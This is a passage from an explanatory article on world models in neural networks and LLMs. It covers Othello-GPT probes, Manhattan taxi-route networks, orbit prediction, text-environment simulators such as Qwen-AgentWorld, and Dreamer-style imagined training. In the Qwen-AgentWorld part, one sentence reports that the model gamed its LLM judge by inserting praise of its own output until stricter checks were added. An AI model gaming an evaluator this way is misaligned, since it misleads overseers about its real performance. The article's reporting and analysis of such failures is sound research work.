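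Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, because Li and colleagues had trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Linear probes then classified about 99.6% of the squares correctly. The researchers could also change the network's record of a square by adding a single vector to its activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

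In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they also learned the layout of the board.

However, the board does not fully explain how Othello-GPT picks moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, the reverse of the order they had expected. This may be because most empty squares are legal moves when few are left, and a simple rule about a square's neighbours may be enough to identify them. Changing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

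In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board state when learning a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had improved neither score.

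The trained networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. This makes sense because the loss at each step depends on the board only through the next move. Differences between boards that matter only several moves later affect training less.

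These results don't contradict the probes, which show that the board can be recovered from the activations. The labelling test shows which features a network picks up most readily from only 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues also point to other work that analysed Othello-GPT and described its method as a "bag of heuristics". This may be a milder criticism than it sounds, because eight layers can't replay a game of 60 moves one at a time. The network has to check many local patterns in parallel, and even an exact algorithm for doing this would look like many small rules.

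### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A street map is an even more convenient test, because anyone can recognize a wrong one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi rides into sequences that gave the origin, the destination and each turn, such as N or SW. They trained three networks to predict the next turn: one on the shortest routes between places, one on noisy versions of these routes, and one on 91 million random walks.

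All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of places not in its training data.

But a high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A network would need to recover the rules to predict the legal moves perfectly in every situation, but a nearly perfect network may still be far from recovering them.

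They therefore looked further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The random-walk network accepted the same continuations in only about half of the cases tested, and the shortest-route network in 10%. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a route, but the map still had streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. Random mistakes could not account for this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

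The same weakness appeared when the networks had to take detours. When a program replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. It fell to 6% when 10% of turns were replaced. The random-walk network still completed 51% of its routes with three quarters of its turns replaced.

Random data also helped in Othello, where the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests and the version trained on championship games did badly. Expert players and efficient taxi drivers use only a small part of the positions and routes that the rules allow, and their moves also depend on their goals. A network can predict those moves well without learning what happens in situations they don't reach.

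### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map of Manhattan, although the obvious conclusion had been that its map was bad.

The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave them one vector per intersection. They could then locate the taxi by finding the vector closest to the current activations. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the position when the taxi was one move from its destination, by subtracting the vector for its real position and adding the vector for another intersection, from which the destination lay in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. When they added the vector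 of a random intersection instead, the figure was 8%.

The network had also learned how the streets connect. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection, fed in a legal move, and looked at which other intersection's vector grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they trained a linear probe for each direction of travel to predict the next intersection from the network's activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right for 89.2% of the legal moves tested at intersections left out of their training. Just by predicting turns, the taxi network had acquired much of these forward dynamics, which an action-conditioned model is trained to learn.

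The network made an illegal move in 8.5% of long rides between randomly chosen places, and in 25.6% when three quarters of its turns were subject to detours. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the network losing track of its position because the codes for different intersections interfere with one another.

The network has 1,600 numbers at each layer to represent more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the differences between the intersections' vectors lie in only 244 dimensions. The vectors therefore can't all be at right angles to one another. On average, the angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour's is 48°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. If the network represents the true position with a strength of 1, the neighbour scores 0.67 even though the taxi isn't there, and noise has to make up the difference of 0.33 before the wrong intersection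 scores higher. At a strength of 0.3, the difference is only 0.1, so a little noise is enough to make the network favour moves that are legal at the wrong intersection.

Most of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. If the network confuses two such intersections, the next turn is usually still legal, and the network can recover its location from its record of recent positions. Grouping states by their legal moves, which looked like a defect in Othello, limits the effect of errors here.

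The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the long test rides, and they account for 57% of the rides that leave the map. Detours cause trouble mainly by putting the taxi in these same unfamiliar situations.

Causal interventions support this diagnosis. Removing the noise from the position code just before an illegal move cut the probability of making one by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Reinforcing the correct position after every move helped only partly. The share of long rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so either something besides localisation is going wrong or the reinforcement was too crude.

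The reanalysis also casts doubt on the earlier test of continuations. For 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, including all 94 pairs that failed the test, the network's activations gave the correct intersection after both routes. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the test partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is.

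The original study was still right about the behaviour and about the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of the intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on noisy versions of those routes. A passenger would notice little difference between a network with a bad map and one that has a good map but loses track of the car's position, but an engineer might fix the second problem by adding longer rides to the training data.

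### Training a network to predict its own next state

Another way to improve the map is to change the loss. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that a transformer has little reason to keep a compact record of the state, because it can always look back at every earlier token. They therefore add a small network f that predicts the transformer's next latent representation hₜ₊₁ from its current one and the next token:

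Loss = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ Σ distance(f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), hₜ₊₁)

The constant λ sets the weight of the added term. A third term, left out here, makes the predicted representation give the same token probabilities as the real one. Engineers can discard f after training and use the transformer as usual.

In the taxi data, the next token is a turn, so the new term trains the network to predict its next state from its current state and an action, much like a JEPA with actions. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies both objectives perfectly, its state hₜ contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee this.

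They trained several networks on the random walks, with six passes through the data instead of the single pass in the original study:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Same continuations after routes that meet | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next latent representation | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

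The new loss gave the best results overall, but predicting several tokens at once did just as well on detours. The advantage may therefore come largely from training the network to predict further ahead, which doesn't require latent prediction. The plain next-token network also scored better than in the original study, where the corresponding figures were 0.50 and 74%, so short training may explain some of the original failure.

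Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained with next-latent prediction and one without it. Their probes recovered the correct next intersection for 94.8% of moves in the first network and 81.9% in the second. But the two networks completed almost the same share of detour rides, 78.5% and 77.5%, so a network can represent the streets more accurately without navigating them much better.

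### Planetary orbits

Board games and street maps have a finite number of states. The motion of planets is continuous, and it has a famous history of accurate prediction without an explanation. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravity also applies to motion that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as a falling apple. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this more general law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The network was a passive predictor because the simulations included no actions.

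The model's predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation a model explains, so 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But after seeing 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also ran a larger test with thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and differed for each of five groups of solar systems. For one group, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search found the correct law when the researchers applied it to a simple model that received the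 true masses, positions and velocities. To make the test fair, they gave the network two force values from every system, because a small planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so a network can't work it out from positions.

### From Kepler to Newton in three changes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the network received and processed positions. They made three changes, each solving one problem.

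The first concerns tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The bins covered a range of 100 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun is one), so the Earth's orbit spans only about 140 of them. An untrained network treats these tokens like unrelated words, with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability given to the true bin, so it penalises a near miss as heavily as a distant one when that probability is the same.

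The network has to learn from the data how the bins are arranged, and it had not fully done so even after 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins. R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Since the force depends on distance, a network that can't place two points accurately is unlikely to get the force right.

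How badly this goes depends on the number of bins V and the amount of data D. In a simpler experiment, with points moving back and forth along a line, the researchers found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes predictions coarser. The alternative is to drop the tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a squared-error loss, so that it doesn't have to learn which positions are close together.

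Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and got worse results. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that accumulated when the network fed its own predictions back in, often until the planet fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Bins partly prevent this by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, while still requiring the network to predict the true next position. This taught it to recover from imperfect inputs. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every amount of training data. Without noise, they did worse than the best token models when data was plentiful, as it had been in the original study.

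The improved network predicted orbits accurately but still had not learned Newton's law. When given 100 earlier positions, it encoded the ellipse's size and shape almost perfectly in its activations (R² about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). It appeared to fit an ellipse to those positions and predict the next ones along it, as in Kepler's description of planetary orbits.

The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. Under Newton's law, these are enough. Two positions give the velocity, the current position gives the force, and together they determine the next step. For a planet at position rₜ, with a short time Δt between observations, the next position is approximately

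rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM rₜ Δt² / |rₜ|³

where M is the mass of the Sun. A network that sees two positions can't easily fit an ellipse, and the probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. The figure for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

Two positions were enough only because the Sun had the same mass in every simulation. When the star's mass varies, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, a network needs at least a third position to measure how strongly the planet accelerates. Choosing the right input length therefore requires knowing something about the physics beforehand. Liu and colleagues also simplified the original task in other ways. They used only probes and did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the predictions changed, so the network may represent the force without using it in the way Newton's law suggests.

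The network with the long input also predicted more accurately. An ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a step computed from two. Fitting a Keplerian ellipse therefore gives a lower training loss, which seems a reasonable outcome if the only goal is to predict undisturbed orbits.

The difference would matter if something changed the orbit, as when a spacecraft fires its engine. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the burn and give the wrong path, whereas a calculation from the current position, velocity and force would remain correct. Recordings of planets contain no engine burns, so they can't distinguish the two methods. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in unfamiliar situations like this but did not test it.

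### What carries over to large language models

The interventions in Othello and Manhattan show fairly clearly that next-token prediction can produce an internal model of an environment. It doesn't do so reliably, and the training data seem to matter at least as much as the objective. Models trained on random walks and random games developed good internal records, while those trained with the same objective on shortest routes and championship games developed poor ones.

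Tokenisation matters most when tokens stand for quantities. Othello squares and street directions are separate items, so nothing is lost by giving each its own token. Coordinates are continuous, so information is lost when they are cut into bins with unrelated tokens. Some robot policies bin movements in a similar way. The problem lies more in the unrelated bins than in autoregressive prediction, since the continuous version of the orbit network was also autoregressive.

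The effects of architecture are less clear. In another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, an agent moved left and right along a line with five positions. Recurrent networks, which must carry their memory forward in a fixed-size state, were better than the transformer at treating sequences as equivalent when they ended in the same position. Larger networks do not always perform better either. A taxi network 384 numbers wide completed 77.5% of detour rides, while one 1,600 numbers wide completed 63.1%. Both had a good map, but the smaller network lost track of its position about a third as often.

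Some evidence suggests that LLMs are similarly inconsistent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave several LLMs logic puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The test included no LLMs released after 2024. The taxi reanalysis is also a reason for caution, because inconsistent answers don't reveal whether a model lacks a representation or fails to use it.

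Improvements in small worlds may not carry over to language. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, next-latent prediction raised the average score on standard language tests only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse. By contrast, it raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 59% on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to reach a target number.

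Failures in small worlds also don't carry over directly to LLMs. The orbit network could learn about gravity only from lists of positions. An LLM is trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, and it can write down the formula or a program that uses it to compute an orbit. Developers also train current LLMs further with feedback on their answers, whereas any further training of these small networks was part of the researchers' tests. The orbit experiment shows that a network may fail to discover a law from raw observations, which is different from failing to apply a law already written down.

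The methods behind these successes are hard to apply to everyday scenes. Othello-GPT learned from 20 million complete game records, and Othello has no chance or hidden information, so the 64 squares describe its entire state. No one has comparable records of kitchens. The probes also require the true state at every step, and nobody can write down the full state of a cup of coffee on a cluttered table. Researchers mostly have to judge whether an LLM can anticipate what happens there by its predictions.

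## Language models tested as predictors of what an action does

In a terminal, where programmers type commands, both the action and the computer's response are text. An LLM that learns to predict recorded terminal sessions token by token therefore learns to predict what commands do, without needing camera images or coordinates divided into bins. For this reason, LLMs should be most likely to work as world models in text and software.

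LLM agents already do very well on software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. But an agent can complete a long task without predicting much, because it can fix its mistakes along the way. Researchers measure prediction by giving a model a situation and an action, asking for the result, and comparing the answer with what happened.

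### A cup in a sink

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, built from 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. The test has 76,369 transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. A state is a structured list of about ten objects and their properties.

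In one transition, the player turns on a sink that has a cup in it. The action directly changes the sink's "on" property to true, and the running sink then fills the cup with water. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answer with the game's own record, and scored the direct and indirect changes both separately and together. If the model predicts that the sink is on but the cup is still empty, its answer is correct for the direct effect but wrong for the transition as a whole.

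GPT-4 received the current state, the action and usually the rules of the game. Among transitions in which something changed, it correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the actions' direct effects, 49.7% of the environment's own changes and 59.9% of the whole transitions. In a small comparison on five games that GPT-4 found hard, people scored 80% and GPT-4 scored 49%. The researchers had picked those transitions so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right, so the gap is weak evidence about the full set.

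GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the test still shows how an average score can hide errors in predicting change. When an action changes nothing, a model can get full marks by copying the old state. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes an LLM trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. The model scored 57% overall, but it was right for 74% of the transitions where nothing changed and 33% of those where something did.

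### Prompting a model and training one

Researchers get an LLM to predict the next state mainly by prompting or training it. In prompting, a researcher describes the environment, perhaps adds a few example transitions, and asks for the result of an action. The weights stay the same, so the model relies on its general knowledge and the prompt. In training, the researcher adjusts the weights on many recorded triples of state, action and result, using the next-token loss on the result. A trained model can learn regularities that nobody has written down, including the exact phrases the environment uses.

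Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared the two approaches in five text environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of software tools. For training data, the researchers let GPT-4o act in the first four environments and recorded 40,000 to 70,000 attempts in each. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 existing examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly:

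| Environment | Best prompted model, with three examples | Trained model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

The prompted models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much larger than the trained one. But some of the gap comes from wording. In TextWorld, three examples raised GPT-5's score from 9% to 44%. The examples show how the game phrases its responses, but three are too few to teach a model much about how doors and keys work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching also underrates predictions in TextWorld, because different sentences can describe the same state.

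The trained model learned more than phrases. When the researchers changed the room layouts in ALFWorld, or used room types absent from the training data, agents succeeded about as often inside the model as in the real environment.

### Seven kinds of software

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's LLMs, took the training approach much further in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained two LLMs to simulate terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The models receive and predict screens as structured text instead of pixels. Training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. The models first learned to predict the environment's responses, then to reason in writing before each prediction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions close to the real response.

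Suppose an agent in a terminal requests data from a server on the same computer and passes the response to a program that formats it. The session has already shown that the software needed to run the server is missing, so the server never started. The request returns nothing, and the formatting program prints an error because its input is empty. Qwen-AgentWorld worked through a chain of six steps before predicting the output in an example like this.

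The Qwen Team built AgentWorldBench to score such predictions, using 2,170 test cases from real software. Another LLM compares each prediction with the real response and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Details that follow from earlier steps, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly, but details that no simulator could know, such as a new process's ID number, only have to be plausible.

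The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 56.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, neither of which had this special training. Partly wrong predictions still earn marks, so the score is not the percentage of predictions that were right. The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point on the developer's own test, which is too small to mean much. The results date from June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

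World-model training raised the larger model's score by only 4.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the smaller one. General-purpose LLMs seem to have largely caught up with specialised simulators, at least when the scoring doesn't require exact wording.

The gains also carried over between kinds of software. When the Qwen Team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, the score for web search rose from 20 to 32. The Qwen Team takes this as evidence that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond. But a model can't learn what is on a particular web page from terminal sessions, so some of the improvement may come from more realistic formatting or more careful reasoning. An LLM judge can also reward the wrong things. During training, the model raised its score by inserting praise of its own output until the researchers added stricter checks.

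### Why predictions fail

#### Hidden state

In ALFWorld, where the model's score was nearly perfect, Li and colleagues gave it a large advantage by describing the full initial state, including the contents of closed drawers, which the agent could not see.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a model for ALFWorld that had only the agent's own observations. Its predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects, as when the agent opens a drawer for the first time. A model can learn from training that a kitchen drawer probably contains cutlery, but it can't learn what is in a particular drawer that the agent hasn't opened. Similarly, no model scored above 38 on the web search part of AgentWorldBench,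 because the response depends on pages the model hasn't seen.

One remedy is to let the model look things up before it predicts. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs read-only access to the real software. To predict what would happen if an agent cancelled an order, for example, the model could read the customer's record and the shop's policy without cancelling anything. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an agent that tried out its plan with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator succeeded 67% of the time when the simulator could look things up, and 10% of the time when it had to predict from a fixed prompt. Across all the tests, lookups beat fixed prompts by an average of 40 percentage points and a trained world model by 12.

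Choosing each lookup after reading the result of the previous one also helps. Suppose every record points to one of ten others, and the answer is three steps away. A model that follows the chain needs at most four lookups. The researchers prove that a model that has to choose all its lookups in advance may need nearly 900 to keep its error rate below 10%.

#### Changes the agent did not cause

GPT-4 was much better at predicting that a sink would turn on than that the cup in it would fill. When it wasn't given the rules of the game, its accuracy on an action's direct effects was still about 71%, but its accuracy on changes that the environment produces by itself fell to 24%. The direct effect is almost spelled out in an action such as "turn on sink", but the model has to know or work out what happens next.

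GPT-4 made some of these errors only when it had to predict both kinds of change at once. It often left a property unchanged that it could predict correctly when asked only about the environment's changes. Predicting the two kinds of change in separate steps might therefore help, as might the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer.

#### Arithmetic

GPT-4 predicted most on-off properties well but made many mistakes with quantities such as temperature. In a game about the temperature of bathwater, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time, compared with 99% for people.

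This failure is probably the easiest to fix, because a model can leave the calculation to a program. Li, Inan and colleagues let their simulator run Python code and use the output directly as part of its prediction. An LLM can also write the whole simulator as a program, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls "code-as-world-model". The computer then applies the rules the same way every time. But someone has to be able to write down the right rules, which is much easier for a web form than for a cup of coffee sliding across a table.

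#### Long rollouts

Wang and colleagues warned that errors would accumulate. If GPT-4 gets 59.9% of transitions right and errors are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The formula is the same as in LeCun's argument against LLMs and has the same weaknesses.

*From Word to World* directly tests longer rollouts. An agent attempted a task entirely inside the trained model, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. The ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

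In WebShop, the model predicted 79% of single steps exactly, so the formula gives about a 10% chance of ten correct steps in a row. The ratio of 0.67 is much better than you would expect from that, probably because many errors don't affect the outcome. For example, if the model predicts the wrong price for a lamp, an agent shopping for shoes can still buy the right pair.

Most of the errors that mattered in WebShop came from the search results, another case of hidden state. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

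Rollouts also went wrong when an agent behaved differently from the one that had produced the training data. In ScienceWorld, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the model was trained only on GPT-4o's attempts, and 0.81 when it was trained on the same amount of data from four different agents. Records of competent behaviour leave out much of what can happen, as with taxi routes and Othello games.

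### Before and after pictures

ALFWorld includes objects such as cups and apples but simulates hardly any physics. If the agent heats an apple in the microwave, the apple becomes hot, and the agent never fails to pick up an apple because it is slippery. Tests with images come closer to the physical world and use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPrediction*, showed models two photographs, taken before and after an action, and asked which of several video clips showed that action. The scenes included cooking, repairs and furniture assembly. To stop models from matching backgrounds, the researchers replaced the original clip with one of the same action in another setting or from another angle. In a second, harder task, the models had to pick the correct order for three to ten actions.

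The best models scored 57% on single actions and 38% on sequences, while people got everything right. The perfect human score is less surprising because people had already checked the examples and removed unclear ones. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) raised the best score on sequences to 45% with a small model trained to judge whether a plan would reach its goal. These scores are from 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is for current models.

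The test also provides little evidence about control. A model can recognise that somebody has sliced a potato without being able to predict how hard to press the knife. Some of the systems tested, including the one that scored 45%, converted the pictures to captions and worked only from those. A caption such as "a cup near the edge of a table" leaves out that the cup is 2 cm from the edge, so it isn't enough to judge whether a 5 cm push is safe. Tests of video models examine physical detail more closely, but those models predict images instead of text.

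### Does better prediction lead to better action?

A prediction helps an agent only if it leads to a better choice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, point out that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one action is worth 80 points and another is worth 100, and a model values the first correctly. If it values the second at 200, it picks the right action despite being off by 100 points. If it values the second at 70, it is off by only 30 points but picks the wrong action. In their experiments with GPT-4o, success depended mostly on predicting a few key steps and less on the total number of steps.

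The Qwen Team found that training an LLM to predict environments also made it a better agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 33% to 40%, although this training included no practice at carrying out tasks. The accuracy of the predictions it wrote down while working rose from 70% to 78%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an address before looking up where to send the message, so it changed the right setting. The model without this training expected the opposite order and ran out of time.

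This looks like good evidence that better prediction produces better action, though the extra training might have helped in some other way. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. They rewarded one version for predicting the true next observation, a second for predicting a false one taken from a different transition, and a third at random.

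| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong next observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on false results made the model's predictions much worse but raised its success rate by almost the same amount as training on true ones. All three trained versions got stuck in loops less often and attempted fewer impossible actions. When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions from the prompt, the version trained on true observations succeeded 9% of the time, compared with about 14% for the other two. Accurate prediction therefore explains little of the improvement in this experiment. The Qwen Team compared its agent only before and after training, so its gains could also owe little to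 accurate prediction.

However, the agents in Che and colleagues' experiment did not use predictions to compare actions. They practised predicting during training, then chose actions in the usual way. Gao and colleagues tested what happens when predictions do influence the choice. Suppose an agent has to wash a plate and put it in a cabinet. It considers going to the sink and going straight to the cabinet. A world model predicts the observation after each action, and a second network, called a *critic*, estimates the probability V of eventually completing the task from there. The value of an action a is

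value(a) = V(predicted next state after a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. With a good critic, going to the sink should win, because putting away a dirty plate ends in failure.

In Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, better predictions led to better actions. Their agent proposed four actions at every step and completed 56.9% of the tasks when it took the most common proposal. When it instead took the action whose predicted outcome a critic valued most, it completed 61.7% with predictions from an LLM that had not been trained as a world model, and 66.4% with predictions from one that had. When the critic saw the real outcomes instead of predictions, the agent completed 70.4%.

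The researchers then used these values to train the agent, so that it could act without the world model. The success rate rose from 63.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 87.5% in ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, with a similar amount of real experience. But the best reinforcement learning methods without a world model did equally well in ALFWorld, so a world model is only one way to get this improvement. In ScienceWorld, where tasks depend more on intermediate steps, the method beat the best alternative by 6.5 points.

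Predictions are also useful before an action that the agent can't undo. In WebShop, an attempt ends when the agent buys something. Li, Wang and colleagues had agents use the world model to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and continue shopping if it predicted failure. With up to four checks per attempt, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. Allowing 50 checks often helped less than allowing a few.

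A simulator can be useful for training even if the worlds it describes are fictional. The Qwen Team had its model invent worlds for a search agent to explore, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. The agent couldn't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it had to learn to search. The team also had the model leave details out of the simulated search results, which taught the agent to open pages instead of relying on summaries. On real searches, the agent scored 50.3% for filling in tables of facts correctly, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained on a live search engine and 34.0% before training. But when the team trained an agent to use software tools without giving the simulator such detailed instructions, the agent's success rate on one test fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%.

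## Agents trained on imagined experience in games

An agent can compare the predicted results of several actions just before it acts, as the ALFWorld agent did when it had to wash a plate. It can also practise inside a world model beforehand and then act from a trained policy. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines this second use as training in which a learned dynamics model generates rollouts, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy improves using those scores, without interacting with the real environment during the update. This practice takes a lot of computation, but mistakes have no consequences in the real environment, and the finished policy doesn't have to simulate futures before it acts.

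### The Dreamer loop

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer series. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which repeats five steps:

1. **Collect.** The agent plays the real game and stores each image xₜ, action aₜ and reward rₜ, along with a flag cₜ that records whether the game continued.
2. **Encode.** An encoder compresses each image into a latent representation zₜ, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary hₜ of the earlier representations and actions.
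3. **Learn the dynamics.** The model predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, without the new image. From hₜ and zₜ together, it predicts the reward and the flag and reconstructs the image.
4. **Imagine.** Starting from a stored moment, a policy network called the *actor* chooses an action, and the model predicts the next latent representation and reward. This continues for 16 steps, without producing any images.
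5. **Train the actor and critic.** A critic learns to estimate the total future reward from each imagined state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to more of it. The improved actor then collects new data.

The world model's loss has three parts:

Loss = Prediction + Dynamics + 0.1 × Representation

Prediction = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Dynamics = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

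Representation = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

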